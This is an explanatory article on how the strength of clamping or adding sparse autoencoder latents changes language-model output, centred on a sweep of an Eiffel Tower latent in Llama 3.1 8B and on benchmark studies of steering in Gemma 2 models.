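# How the Strength of Clamping a Sparse Autoencoder Latent Changes a Language Model's Output

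## Clamping a latent and measuring how hard it is clamped

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and it carries its intermediate results from layer to layer as long lists of numbers. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separate, much simpler network that rewrites each list as a short sum of parts, some of which track a recognisable concept. Researchers test what a part does by clamping it, which means fixing its value by hand while the model writes, and reading the resulting text. In the best-known case, described in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) clamped a part of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

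The model's output depends heavily on the value at which a latent is clamped, and published settings differ. Many of Anthropic's examples clamp a latent at five to ten times its highest value on ordinary text, while Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, found the best setting near twice that value in a similar experiment on a small open model. Comparing these figures requires knowing how the highest value was determined, what the clamp adds to the model's internal state, and how output quality was judged.

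### From residual stream to latent

Both models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. At each token position, a transformer maintains a vector called the residual stream. Each layer computes an output from this vector and adds it back in, so at any depth the vector is the sum of all previous layers' outputs. Anything a researcher adds at one layer is therefore carried forward to every later layer.

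The separate entries of the vector mean little on their own. The case for SAEs rests on the assumption that concepts correspond to directions in the space of possible vectors, and that a model packs in far more of these directions than its vector has entries. An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes the activation vector x (the residual stream at one token) and computes one number for each entry in a large dictionary:

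fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Training sets the weights wᵢ and the offset bᵢ, and ReLU turns any negative result into zero. Each dictionary entry is a latent (many papers, *Scaling Monosemanticity* among them, say "feature"), and fᵢ(x) is its activation at that token. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from these numbers:

SAE(x) = b₀ + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

The vector dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction, which is what the latent contributes when it is active, and b₀ is a constant. Training looks for weights that make the following quantity small on average:

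‖x − SAE(x)‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ(x)·‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes every active latent, with a strength set by λ, and so pushes most activations to exactly zero. In the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained, with dictionaries of about one million to 34 million latents, fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average. The factor ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of the decoder direction. Without it, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to match, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged. The factor also allows a convention used in the rest of this account, in which each direction is scaled to length 1 and its activation is multiplied by the old length. The activation then equals the size of the latent's contribution.

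A sparse autoencoder approximates a model's activation vector as a sum of decoder directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation. The dictionary holds thousands of directions, but only a handful are used for any one vector. The approximation is not exact, because the dictionary doesn't capture some of the vector.

### The clamp

That unexplained remainder matters for how the clamp works. Templeton and colleagues split the residual stream into the SAE's reconstruction and the reconstruction error, x = SAE(x) + error(x). They then changed one latent's activation inside the reconstruction, left the error term alone, and let the later layers run on the new sum. Because the decoder is a plain weighted sum, moving one activation from f(x) to a chosen value c changes the reconstruction by (c − f(x))·d and by nothing else. Putting the error back gives

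x' = SAE(x) + (c − f(x))·d + error(x) = x + (c − f(x))·d

Here f(x) is the latent's natural activation at that token and d is its decoder direction, scaled to length 1. Researchers usually set c = k × m, where m is the latent's highest recorded activation and k is a multiplier. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares methods of controlling a model's output, uses the same formula, with the error term and a factor times the maximum activation.

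Keeping the error ensures that any change in the text comes from the clamped latent. Anthropic's SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, which leaves up to about a third unexplained. A model that received only the reconstruction would lose that unexplained part at every token, so its output would change even with nothing clamped, and this change would be mixed with the latent's effect. With the error kept, setting c equal to f(x) returns x exactly.

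Templeton and colleagues applied the clamp at every token position. The encoder never outputs a negative number, but c can be negative, which gives the model a negative multiple of the direction. Clamping at k = 0 is also an intervention, because it switches the latent off wherever it would have been active.

The common alternative is additive steering, which adds a fixed amount of the direction on top of whatever is already there:

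x' = x + α·d

Suppose the target is 10. If the latent is inactive at some token, clamping it to 10 and adding 10 have the same effect. If its natural activation is 4, clamping adds 6 to reach 10, whereas adding 10 brings it to 14. If its natural activation is 12, clamping subtracts 2. A typical latent is inactive on nearly all ordinary text, so the two methods start out almost identical. They diverge once the steered text has turned to the latent's concept and the latent begins to activate on its own.

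*Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering* (2026), a study of speech synthesis, describes additive steering as open-loop control and clamping as closed-loop control. The additive rule pushes equally hard at every token, and because the model conditions on its own earlier output, the pushes can compound. The clamp's push shrinks to zero as the state nears its target. In the speech study, applying the clamp a second time changes nothing, because the same vector both measures and changes the state. An SAE measures with its encoder and writes with its decoder, and their directions can differ, so re-encoding the state after the clamp may give a value somewhat different from c.

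Both rules have variants. Wu and colleagues also tried a minimum clamp, which raises a latent to the target but never lowers it. Some speech researchers rescale the edited vector to its original length, so that the edit changes only its direction.

### Three ways of stating strength

Papers state the strength of these interventions in three ways. One is the multiple of the maximum, k = c ÷ m, which is the clamped value divided by the latent's maximum recorded activation. Additive steering can also be measured this way, and Wu and colleagues set their α to a factor times a maximum activation.

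Relative strength is the length of the added vector divided by the length of the residual stream activation. *How Far Can You Steer* (2026) uses the typical activation length at the steered layer, estimated from unsteered text. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses each token's own activation length, so the added vector scales with the activation.

A bare coefficient is the number α or c reported without a reference scale. It is the easiest measure to report but the hardest to reuse, because the length of the residual stream varies with depth and between model families, so a value that is negligible at one layer can overwhelm another. SAEs also differ in scale, and *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) notes that the same raw value may affect one model and leave another unchanged. The paper's solution is to multiply the coefficient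 by the ratio of the two SAEs' average nonzero activations. Like dividing by m, this corrects for the SAE's scale but doesn't directly account for the length of the residual stream.

Converting between the first two takes one step. The direction d has length 1, so the vector that the clamp adds has length |c − f(x)|. Where the latent is naturally silent this is simply c, or k × m. Dividing by the typical activation length r gives

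relative strength ≈ k × m ÷ r

Two clamps that are both reported as "5×" can differ in relative strength. In a hypothetical example, clamping a latent with a maximum of 6 to five times its maximum adds a vector of length 30. The relative strength is 0.75 in a layer where the typical length is 40, but 2.5 in a layer where the typical length is 12.

The formula is approximate because the clamp adds less than k × m where the latent is already active, and because individual tokens have activations longer or shorter than r. The values of m and r also have to be in the same units. SAE training often rescales the activations first. Templeton and colleagues, for example, rescaled theirs so that the average squared length equalled the number of entries in the vector. If m comes from such an SAE, r should be measured after the same rescaling.

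The least reliable part of this measurement is m, because the highest value in a sample can only stay the same or rise as the sample grows. For a rare latent, the sample has to be large to contain any strong example. The Eiffel Tower latent that Louapre used is active on about 0.007% of tokens, so a sample of ten thousand tokens could easily contain none. If the maximum in a small sample is half the maximum in a larger one, a clamp reported as 4× using the small sample would be 2× using the larger one, although the model received the same vector.

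A latent's recorded maximum depends on the kind of text searched as well as the amount. Anthropic's maximum is the highest activation over the SAE's training data, which contained none of the formatted conversations the finished model handles. The strongest recorded examples for Louapre's latent come from a collection of chats. Wu and colleagues could use either the maximum listed on Neuronpedia (a public website that hosts SAEs and their latents) or one computed from their own evaluation data, and the choice made little difference to their scores. Some latents' maxima may also level off as more text is searched. The top seven recorded activations for the Eiffel Tower latent are within 3% of one another, which suggests that more text of the same kind would not raise its maximum much.

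### Scoring the output

A few samples can show whether a clamp had an effect, but comparing dozens of strengths requires a score, usually given by another language model. Wu and colleagues had a language model score each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 on concept inclusion (how well it incorporates the latent's concept), instruction following (how well it relates to what the user asked), and fluency (how well it reads). Louapre used the same scheme with a different judge and told it to ignore grammar and coherence when scoring concept inclusion. An answer that repeats "Eiffel Tower" endlessly can therefore still earn a concept inclusion score above 0, so the fluency score is needed to detect the failure.

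Wu and colleagues combine the three marks C, I and F by their harmonic mean:

H = 3 ÷ (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

As any one mark approaches zero, its reciprocal grows without limit and H falls to zero, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and marks of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2. This severity is useful because the unsteered model answers fluently and helpfully but never mentions the concept, so its marks are 0, 2 and 2. An ordinary average would give it 1.33 and rank it above a steered answer that earned 1 on everything, while the harmonic mean gives it 0.

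The score is computed for each answer separately, so the average marks can look better than the scores. Suppose that at some strength half the answers are on the concept but broken (2, 0, 0) and half are fluent but unaffected by the clamping (0, 2, 2). Each of the three marks averages 1, which looks like moderate success, but every answer scores zero.

Judges are slow and their marks are coarse, since the harmonic mean of three marks can take only five values. Louapre therefore added measures that a short program can compute. The most useful for spotting breakdown is the share of runs of three consecutive words that repeat an earlier run in the answer. The phrase "the tower the tower the tower" contains four runs, two of them repeats, so it scores 0.5. Normal prose stays near zero, and in short answers a value above 0.2 tends to go with damaged fluency. The measure does not detect nonsense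 that never repeats itself. A second measure, surprise, is the average negative log probability that the unsteered model assigns to each token of the steered answer. It rises when the text turns to an unexpected subject and also when it turns to gibberish, so it has to be read alongside the other scores. The crudest check is whether the answer contains the word "Eiffel".

As the clamp gets stronger, the output usually passes through three regimes on these scores. While the added vector is small, the text reads like the unmodified model's, with no sign of the concept and near-full marks for fluency and instruction following. In the usable range above that, the concept appears and the answer still makes sense. At still higher strengths, the text loops or falls apart, and the marks for fluency and instruction following drop towards zero. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes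 the same two failures for activation steering in general, with too little strength leaving the behaviour unchanged and too much degrading performance. It notes that practitioners currently choose the strength by ad hoc tuning. To find the usable range for a given latent, researchers run a sweep, in which the model answers the same prompts at a series of strengths and the judge marks every answer.

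## A full sweep of one latent: the Eiffel Tower in Llama 3.1 8B

Louapre varied the strength of the Eiffel Tower latent from a level with no visible effect to one that produced gibberish, and took six measures at every strength. He wanted to reproduce Golden Gate Claude, the public demo of the bridge experiment, which Anthropic shut down after 24 hours. He used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small chat model from Meta that anyone can download, and replaced the bridge with the Eiffel Tower because he lives in Paris.

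### Choosing the latent and the range

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and the public SAEs that Louapre used cover seven of them, from layer 3 to layer 27. He looked in the middle layers, where researchers usually expect to find the more abstract version of a concept. Latents in early layers tend to respond to particular words in the input, and latents in late layers tend to activate when the model is about to produce particular words. Anthropic had also used a middle layer for the Golden Gate Bridge but did not disclose which one.

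The SAE for layer 15 has 131,072 latents, according to Neuronpedia, and only one of them, number 21576, clearly stood for the Eiffel Tower. Its strongest recorded activations, which reach 4.77, fall on "el", the last of the three tokens in "Eiffel" ("E", "iff" and "el"). Neuronpedia also lists the tokens that the decoder direction would make more likely if it acted directly on the output, bypassing the later layers. For this latent, the list includes "lump", "stalk" and "Vintage", all with tiny effects, but no word for Paris or the tower. Steering with this latent must therefore produce text about the tower mainly through its effect on the layers after 15.

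To limit the steering strength, Louapre reasoned that the added vector should be no longer than the activation it is added to. He measured activation lengths on the opening lines of *Moby Dick* and found that the typical length is about equal to the layer number. The limit at layer 15 is therefore about 15, or about three times the latent's maximum activation. Anthropic's range of five to ten times the maximum would be about 25 to 50 for this latent. In informal trials with an online steering tool, he almost always got gibberish above 20.

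The sweep used additive steering, so the coefficient α is also the length of the added vector. At each value of α, the model answered 50 prompts, using at most 256 tokens per answer. The temperature was 1.0, so the model sampled each token from its own probabilities and could answer the same prompt differently on different runs. GPT-OSS, an open-weight reasoning model, was the judge and gave the three marks. A program computed repetition, surprise and whether the answer contained "eiffel".

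### The curve

The results fall into three ranges of α. The table converts them with a maximum of 4.77 and a typical activation length of 15.

| Coefficient α | Multiple of the maximum | Relative strength | Concept inclusion | Fluency and instruction following | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Below about 1 | Below 0.33 | Zero | Close to 2, as without steering | Minimal |
| 5 to 10 | About 1 to 2.1 | 0.33 to 0.67 | Rises | Fall, with a threshold at 7 to 9 | Rises |
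| Above 10 | Above 2.1 | Above 0.67 | Falls again | Fall to zero | High |

Below a strength of 5, the judge's marks are about the same for the steered and ordinary models, and the surprise score hardly changes. This range covers all of the latent's natural activations, since its recorded maximum is slightly below 5. Adding the latent to unrelated text at the strength it reaches on the word "Eiffel" is not enough to make the model mention the tower.

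Between strengths of 5 and 10, the model starts to mention the tower and its answers get worse. Fluency and instruction following drop abruptly at around 7 to 9, which is about half the typical activation length at this layer. On average, therefore, no strength makes the concept strongly present without damaging the text.

Above 10 the answers turn into strings such as "E E E E E", and the concept score falls along with the other scores. "E" is the first of the three pieces of "Eiffel", but a reader would not recognise the output as a reference to the tower. Concept inclusion therefore rises to a peak and then falls as the latent is clamped more strongly.

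Repetition accounts for most of the loss in fluency and instruction following. Across the sweep, the share of repeated three-word runs has a correlation of −0.90 with each, so counting repeats predicts the judge's scores on both rather well. Its correlation with concept inclusion is zero, which fits a concept score that rises and then collapses while repetition keeps growing, since a linear correlation does not capture a relationship that reverses. Concept inclusion correlates negatively with fluency (−0.37) and instruction following (−0.28), which reflects the trade-off between expressing the concept and preserving these two qualities.

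The search for the word "eiffel" was a weak substitute for the judge, with a correlation of only 0.45 between them. The model sometimes misspelled the name, which the judge accepted and the search missed, and it could also refer to the tower without naming it. But the judge sometimes gave no credit for a mention of Paris or of a large metal structure, so the concept marks may understate how early the latent begins to influence the text.

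### Picking the best strength

At α = 8.5 the marks are about 0.75 for concept inclusion, 1.5 for instruction following and 1.0 for fluency. Their plain average is 1.08, below the unsteered model's 1.33, so by that measure no steering would have scored best. Louapre used the harmonic mean instead, which was highest in the sweep at α = 8.5, at about 0.45 out of 2. That strength is 1.8 times the latent's maximum, which he rounds to about twice, and 0.57 of the typical activation length.

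The exact value deserves some caution, because the harmonic mean curve is very noisy. Louapre gives a rule for the smallest difference that a comparison of two equal groups can detect at the usual 5% level. In units of the standard deviation, it is

d = 1.96 × 2 ÷ √N

where N is the number of answers in both groups together. With 50 answers at each strength, N is 100 and d is about 0.39. Suppose that two thirds of the answers at some strength score 0 and the rest average 1.3, which would give a mean close to the one he observed. The standard deviation is then about 0.6, and two strengths have to differ by roughly 0.24 before the difference stands out from chance. That is more than half the height of the peak. A best setting of 8 or 9 would be hard to exclude on this evidence, whereas the collapse above 10 is much too large to be noise.

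To estimate the score at 8.5 more precisely, he ran a second test on 400 prompts, half of AlpacaEval (a public collection of about 800 instructions), and allowed answers of up to 512 tokens. With 400 answers per group, the smallest detectable difference is 0.14 standard deviations by the same formula. He compared the steered model with an unsteered one that had a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) to refer to the Eiffel Tower in every response.

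The steered model scored 1.03 on concept inclusion, 1.35 on instruction following and 0.78 on fluency. The model prompted with a plain instruction did better on every measure, with a fluency score of 1.55. Its harmonic mean was 1.67, compared with 0.44 for the steered model. About 27% of the three-word sequences in the steered answers were repeats, above the 20% level at which short answers tend to get worse.

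An answer with no zero marks has a harmonic mean of at least 1, so the average of 0.44 means that at least 56% of the answers scored zero on at least one of concept, instruction and fluency. If every answer had earned exactly the average on each mark, the harmonic mean would have been 1.0. The prompted model's average of 1.67 means that at least 83% of its answers had no zero.

The overall score barely changed between the sweep and the larger test, but its components did. Concept inclusion rose from about 0.75 to 1.03, while fluency fell from about 1.0 to 0.78 and instruction following from 1.5 to 1.35. Longer answers may explain this, since 512 tokens give the model more room both to mention the tower and to start repeating itself. Part of the shift could also be chance, because the sweep used only 50 prompts.

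### Prompts with different thresholds

Louapre's informal trials, in which two prompts needed different strengths, help explain the high failure rate at the best setting. Asked "Who are you?" with a coefficient of 8, the model claimed to be a large metal structure, and at 11 it produced repetitive gibberish. When he asked for ideas for starting a business, a coefficient of 8 had no obvious effect, apart from a possible leaning towards French food and culture, and 11 produced a clear mention of the Eiffel Tower.

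*Neurostimulation‑Style Steering of LLMs*, a transcript of a video in which Louapre demonstrates the method, also includes results for the business prompt at lower strengths. The unsteered model suggested e-commerce and services. The steered model suggested food and bakeries at strength 4, and wine and travel at 8, without explicitly mentioning the tower in either case. If the shift at 4 is real, the latent already influences the text at 0.84 times its maximum, where the judge's concept score is still zero. However, these are single answers, and an unsteered model could also suggest a bakery. The video also shows steering take effect partway through a sentence. Asked "Who are you?", the ordinary model begins by calling itself a large language model. The steered reply is identical up to the word "large", then continues with "metal structure".

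One plausible reason for the difference between the two prompts is that the identity question leaves the model less freedom. Its answer is short, and changing one word is enough to make the model say it is a tower. A list of business ideas can continue in many sensible ways that have nothing to do with Paris. Louapre doesn't test this explanation, and doing so would take many more prompts.

Because of differences like these, an average over prompts can hide how abruptly the output changes for each one. Suppose each prompt has its own usable range, 2 units wide, and the ranges start at points spread evenly between 6 and 10. For any one prompt, the tower appears abruptly at one strength, and the text breaks down 2 units later. The share of successful prompts, however, rises gradually from zero at 6 to one half at 8, stays there until 10, and falls gradually to zero at 12. At α = 9, half of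 the prompts succeed (those whose range starts between 7 and 9), a quarter have already broken down, and a quarter show no effect yet.

In this imaginary case, no single strength succeeds on more than half of the prompts, although every prompt has a strength that works. Averaging over prompts would give a smooth, mediocre curve even though each prompt's own curve is sharp and reaches a good result. The measured results partly resemble this case, since Louapre found a very large spread at any given strength, with good answers to some prompts and complete failures on others. But some of the spread must come from random sampling at temperature 1.0. Separating the two sources would require running each prompt several times at each strength and plotting a curve for each prompt, and the published curves are averages over prompts. Still, the fairly sudden drop in average fluency around 7 to 9 suggests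 that the strengths at which outputs break down don't vary very widely between prompts.

Users of the public demo saw the same unevenness. The AI Weirdness post *get working on your april fools eiffel tower* reports that open-ended requests, such as pranks or pickup lines, drew out the most Eiffel Tower content. Some answers were garbled, and others looked like normal text and didn't mention the tower. The model also tended to write about towers in general, elevators, views, climbing and celebrations.

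In one of the blogger's examples, a single reply goes through most of the stages seen as the clamping strength increases. Asked about the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began with an ordinary introduction, then compared the height of the bridge's towers with that of the Eiffel Tower, and in the next item produced an unpunctuated run of phrases about sunrise views and magical moments. An answer can evidently break down partway through. A fluency score for the whole answer doesn't show where it broke down, so scores for short and long answers aren't directly comparable.

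### Clamping, temperature and the repetition penalty

After fixing the strength at 8.5, Louapre reran the evaluation with clamping instead of addition. Concept inclusion rose, both in the judge's scores and in the number of answers containing "eiffel", and the other measures did not get worse. AxBench had found the opposite on Google's Gemma models, and he suggests that the difference in model or concept may explain the disagreement.

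He considers two ways in which clamping could help. It could prevent the overshoot that addition risks once the text is already about the tower, or it could counteract suppression, if other parts of the model counter the added vector. He sees a possible sign of suppression in answers where the model claims to be the Eiffel Tower and then denies it. Less overshoot should mainly improve fluency, and fluency did not improve, so he leans towards suppression but notes that he has not confirmed it. Even if he is right, a clamp at layer 15 can cancel only the suppression already present at that layer, not anything that later layers do to counter the vector.

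The rule that the public demo applies is also different from the clamp that Templeton and colleagues used. Its code, on Hugging Face, never consults the SAE's encoder. It measures how far the activation already extends along the decoder direction (the projection x · d), removes that amount, and adds the chosen strength c:

x' = x + (c − x · d)·d

Anthropic's version subtracts the latent's activation f(x), which is zero on nearly all text. The projection x · d is generally not zero, even where the latent is inactive. If x · d is −2 at some token, a clamp at 8.5 adds a vector of length 10.5, and if it is 3, the clamp adds one of length 5.5. After the clamp, every token has exactly 8.5 along the direction, whereas plain addition preserves the natural variation.

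If the study's evaluation used the same rule, part of the gain in concept inclusion could come from stronger steering at tokens with a negative projection. Suppression from earlier layers would produce such negative values, so the two explanations overlap. Sweeping the clamp strength would help tell them apart, because that extra steering would shift the whole curve, including the best strength, to the left. Louapre tested the single-latent clamp only at 8.5.

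To reduce repetition, he next lowered the temperature to 0.5, which makes the model favour its most likely tokens more strongly, and added a repetition penalty of 1.1, which lowers the score of every token already in the answer. Repetition fell and fluency clearly improved, with no loss of concept inclusion or instruction following. He changed both settings at once, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed, though only the penalty is designed to reduce repetition.

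Both settings act after the last layer, on the model's scores for the next token. They change which token the program picks but leave the steering vector at layer 15 unchanged. Some of the damage at 8.5 can therefore be avoided without weaker steering, because reasonable alternatives to the looping token still score high enough that a modest penalty lets the program pick them. This gain may not belong in a comparison between methods, however. AxBench omits a repetition penalty from its evaluation because ordinary users often don't set one.

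Louapre reports that about 20% of prompts still received at least one zero mark. This figure presumably describes one of the improved configurations, because the arithmetic above implies that plain addition at 8.5 failed on at least 56% of prompts.

### Steering up to eight latents

Even with the clamp and the penalty, concept inclusion stayed far below 2. One possible cause was the use of a single latent. SAE training often splits a concept across several latents that are active together or in slightly different contexts, and raising only one of them might produce an internal state that never occurs when the model processes ordinary text. If so, raising several latents at once by smaller amounts should bring out the concept with less damage.

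Louapre found 19 latents that unambiguously referred to the Eiffel Tower, after discarding those for Paris, for landmarks in general and for word fragments such as "iff". He left out nine in the early layers 3 and 7 and two in layer 27, and kept the eight in layers 11, 15, 19 and 23. Each of these eight latents needs its own strength. Trying every combination of ten values per latent would mean testing 100 million settings, and a language model would have to judge the answers at each one.

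He therefore used Bayesian optimization, a search method that builds a statistical estimate of the score from the trials so far and uses it to choose the next setting to try. Each trial was one answer to one prompt. Most settings in such a search give a harmonic mean of zero, which offers no clue about the direction of improvement, so for those cases he added a small penalty computed from the cheap measures:

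|surprise − 1.2| + 3 × (share of repeated three-word runs)

The constants 1.2 and 3 made this quantity track the judge's marks most closely. The penalty is smallest for an answer that moderately surprises the unsteered model and does not repeat itself. The search could then distinguish a setting that almost worked from one that was far off, even when both scored zero.

Using two latents (one in layer 15 and one in layer 19) or all eight raised the harmonic mean only slightly above the result for one latent. Fluency and instruction following improved somewhat, while concept inclusion fell slightly. The harmonic mean may have favored this tradeoff because fluency and instruction following tend to rise together, so a setting that preserves text quality improves two of the three scores while lowering the third.

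The small gain has two possible explanations, and the study's results can't distinguish them. The search may have missed the best combination, since it was optimizing a noisy target over eight dimensions. Or the latents may be redundant, so that raising one already produces whatever the others would add. The latents in layers 15 and 19 share several of their strongest example texts, which suggests redundancy, although Louapre calls this evidence anecdotal. A direct check would be to steer up only the layer 15 latent and measure the later ones. If they rise too, then steering them as well mostly adds more of the same effect.

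He regards the results as hard to generalize because they come from one concept in one small model. The boundaries at 5 and 10 and the threshold at 7 to 9 also depend on the sweep's settings, which were plain addition at temperature 1.0 with no repetition penalty. Adding the penalty repaired much of the damage at 8.5, so it might also raise the strength at which the text breaks down. Testing that would require a second sweep.

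## Sweeps over many latents, layers and models

Other researchers have swept many latents, not just the one for the Eiffel Tower, in Google's Gemma 2 family of open models. Their curves have the same general shape as Louapre's, but the best strength varies from latent to latent, and some latents never produce text that is both coherent and about the concept.

### AxBench: 500 concepts at each of four sites

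Wu and colleagues steered the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, at layers 10 and 20 of 26, and Gemma 2 9B, at layers 20 and 31 of 42. For each of these layers, they took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for the latents of a public SAE, so every concept had a corresponding latent. Language models had written most of the labels.

The main experiments used additive steering with 14 factors, from 0.2 to 5 times the latent's maximum activation. For each concept, the model answered ten instructions at every factor, using at most 128 tokens per answer. Wu and colleagues used five of the instructions to find the factor with the highest harmonic mean, then reported the score at that factor on the other five. This split keeps a factor that did well by chance on the first five from inflating the reported score.

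The SAE latents averaged 0.165 out of 2, ranging from 0.140 at layer 31 of the larger model to 0.191 at its layer 20. Prompting the model to bring in the concept averaged 0.894. As with Louapre's latent, the low mean implies that few answers avoided a zero mark. At most 17% did, even at the strength that had looked best for each concept. By the same arithmetic, at least 45% of the prompted answers avoided one.

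As the factor rose, the instruction-following score fell steadily for every steering method in the benchmark. In earlier layers, the concept score rose and then fell, as it did in Louapre's sweep at layer 15 of 32. In later layers, it generally kept rising up to the largest factor tested. This may be because a late latent acts almost directly on the choice of the next word, so steering it too strongly makes the model repeat words for the concept, which the judge still credits. A change in an earlier layer goes through much more processing, and too large a change can leave nothing recognisable in the output, as with the strings of "E" in the Eiffel Tower sweep.

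Some latents can be steered much harder than the Eiffel Tower latent before the text collapses. Louapre's Eiffel Tower text collapsed at a little over twice the maximum, but Wu and colleagues print a sample answer from layer 20 of the 9B model steered at four times the maximum. The latent was labelled "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". Asked to explain natural selection, the model calls it "a resounding success" and praises the turnout and the energy of the participants, as if reviewing a well-attended event. The answer is odd, but it is readable and clearly reflects the concept.

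In a separate test, the same researchers replaced addition with clamping and widened the grid to 0.4 to 100 times the maximum, which includes Anthropic's range of five to ten. The average score fell to 0.088. The drop was larger at layer 10 of the 2B model, where addition scored 0.177 and clamping 0.063, than at layer 31 of the 9B model, where addition scored 0.140 and clamping 0.120. The SAEs may explain part of this difference. For the 2B model, Wu and colleagues had only SAEs trained on the base model (the version before chat training), and they applied them to the chat model. Addition uses only the decoder direction, but clamping also uses the encoder, so a mismatch between SAE and model should hurt clamping more. They did not test this, and the two models differ in other ways.

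The benchmark paper also reports that small clamping factors changed the output in much the same way as large ones, raising the concept score and lowering instruction following. Under Anthropic's rule this shouldn't happen, because clamping an inactive latent to a small value adds only a small vector. A possible cause is that the paper's formula computes the latent's current value as the plain product of the activation vector and the encoder weights, leaving out the offset and the step that sets weak responses to zero. If the code does the same, the current value is rarely zero. For example, at a token where the product is −30, clamping to a target of 2 would add a vector of length 32. The benchmark's clamping results may therefore not apply to the clamp that Templeton and colleagues used.

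### Nine topics at one layer

AxBench has many concepts but only ten answers per concept at each strength. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, used fewer concepts but more samples. They steered the base version of Gemma 2 2B at layer 12 toward nine topics, including anger, London and weddings, and generated 256 short texts at each strength, all continuing the words "I think". OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored every text for topic and for coherence. The researchers averaged the scores, rescaled them to run from 0 to 1, and multiplied the two. They measured strength as the length of the added vector, without dividing by a maximum activation.

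Unsteered text scored 0.64 for coherence and 0 for topic, so the product of the two scores was 0. A vector that put the topic into every text without reducing coherence would have a product of about 0.64. At their best strengths, the SAE decoder directions averaged 0.129. Praise (0.265) and weddings (0.263) scored highest. London scored 0.006, and no strength in the sweep made the model mention the city.

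Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, repeated the nine-topic test with 100 texts instead of 256. Their average for decoder directions was 0.140, and every topic's result was within 0.05 of the earlier one, so the differences between topics are not sampling noise. In the 9B model, also at layer 12, both groups found higher averages (0.218 and 0.227). The French topic rose from 0.059 to 0.327 in the first study and from 0.047 to 0.329 in the second. Layer 12 is nearly halfway through the smaller model but less than a third of the way through the larger one, and the two SAEs have different latents, so these results can't separate the effect of the model from the effects of depth and latent.

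Both papers also propose better steering vectors, which show most clearly how the two scores change with strength. Chalnev and colleagues steered with 50,000 different vectors and recorded which latents became more active when the model processed the text it had produced. They fitted a linear rule to these records to predict a vector's effects, then used the rule to build a vector for a chosen latent, a method they call SAE-Targeted Steering. With the same method, layer and model, the London vector's topic score climbed past 0.9 and stayed high as strength rose, while the wedding vector's peaked at about 0.75 and then fell.

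Coherence eventually dropped for both. With the London vector, length 100 was best, and the texts at that length mentioned galleries, family visits and a television series. Above length 160, nearly all the texts were about fashion shows and art exhibitions. A judge that reads one text at a time can't detect this narrowing of topics.

Soo and colleagues measured the damage to language modelling using perplexity, which rises as a model predicts ordinary text less well. Up to a vector length of about 40, the SAE decoder directions hurt the 2B model's predictions more than the other vectors did. Near 40, perplexity turned upward for every method, and above 150 all the output was incoherent. Their own vectors, which combine several latents that distinguish examples of a behaviour from counterexamples, worked best at lengths well beyond 40, such as 80 for the topic of love in the 2B model. The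 highest combined score therefore came at a strength where the model's predictions had already begun to suffer, much as Louapre's best setting already damaged fluency.

### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

The London result shows that a plausible label does not guarantee an effect. Chalnev and colleagues describe a latent that activates on the names of months in dates such as "1st of January". Steering with it made the model write the digits of years. This is reasonable because a year often follows a month, but a label based on the activating text describes what comes before the effect rather than the effect itself.

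Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, turned this difference into a test. For each latent they drew up a list like Neuronpedia's, of the 20 tokens that its decoder direction directly favours. The input score is the share of the latent's strongest activating tokens that appear in that list. To get the output score, they steered the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with a large factor of 10 and looked at the best-placed token from the list:

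P = (1 − r ÷ V) × p

r is the token's rank among the model's predictions, V is the vocabulary size and p is the token's probability. The output score is P with steering minus P without it. It approaches 1 when steering makes one of the listed tokens almost certain, and stays near 0 when steering leaves all of them improbable.

Across 100 random latents from every layer of both Gemma models, input scores were high in the first half of the network and output scores were high in the last third. Both scores were low in the layers between, and few latents scored high on both.

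For example, a latent in layer 22 whose list consists of forms of "hair" has an output score of 0.81. Given the opening "She saw a", a weak push had no effect, the best strength produced text about a girl whose hair was a mess, and a high strength made the model repeat "hair". These are the same three regimes as in the Eiffel Tower curve. A latent in layer 8 that activates on the word "primary" has an output score close to zero. A weak push did nothing, and a medium one produced a sentence about a teacher, which the researchers count as no effect. A strong push produced "school" over and over, as though the previous word had been "primary". The text went from unaffected to broken, so this latent either has no usable range or has one too narrow to show up at these three strengths.

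To test the output score on a larger scale, Arad and colleagues steered each random latent with 12 factors from 0.2 to 20, over 50 short prompts, and counted how many of its 20 listed tokens appeared in each text. The average across all latents was 0.5 to 0.6 tokens per text. Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.9 raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4, while keeping a random set of the same size made no significant difference. This measure favours latents that act directly on the output, since a text can be about the concept without containing any of the listed tokens.

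The Eiffel Tower latent does steer the model, but its list has no word for the tower, so its output score would presumably be low and a strict filter would discard it. The latent lies near the middle of Llama, and Arad and colleagues find low scores of both kinds in that region of Gemma.

Their rerun of AxBench avoids this bias because a model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judges the answers. It covered layers 20 and 31 of the 9B model. With every latent included, the SAEs scored 0.293 at layer 20 and 0.387 at layer 31. Dropping latents with an output score below 0.1 raised these scores to 0.546 and 0.470. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over Wu and colleagues' original scores of 0.191 and 0.140. Compared with their own unfiltered rerun, however, the scores rose by a factor of only 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

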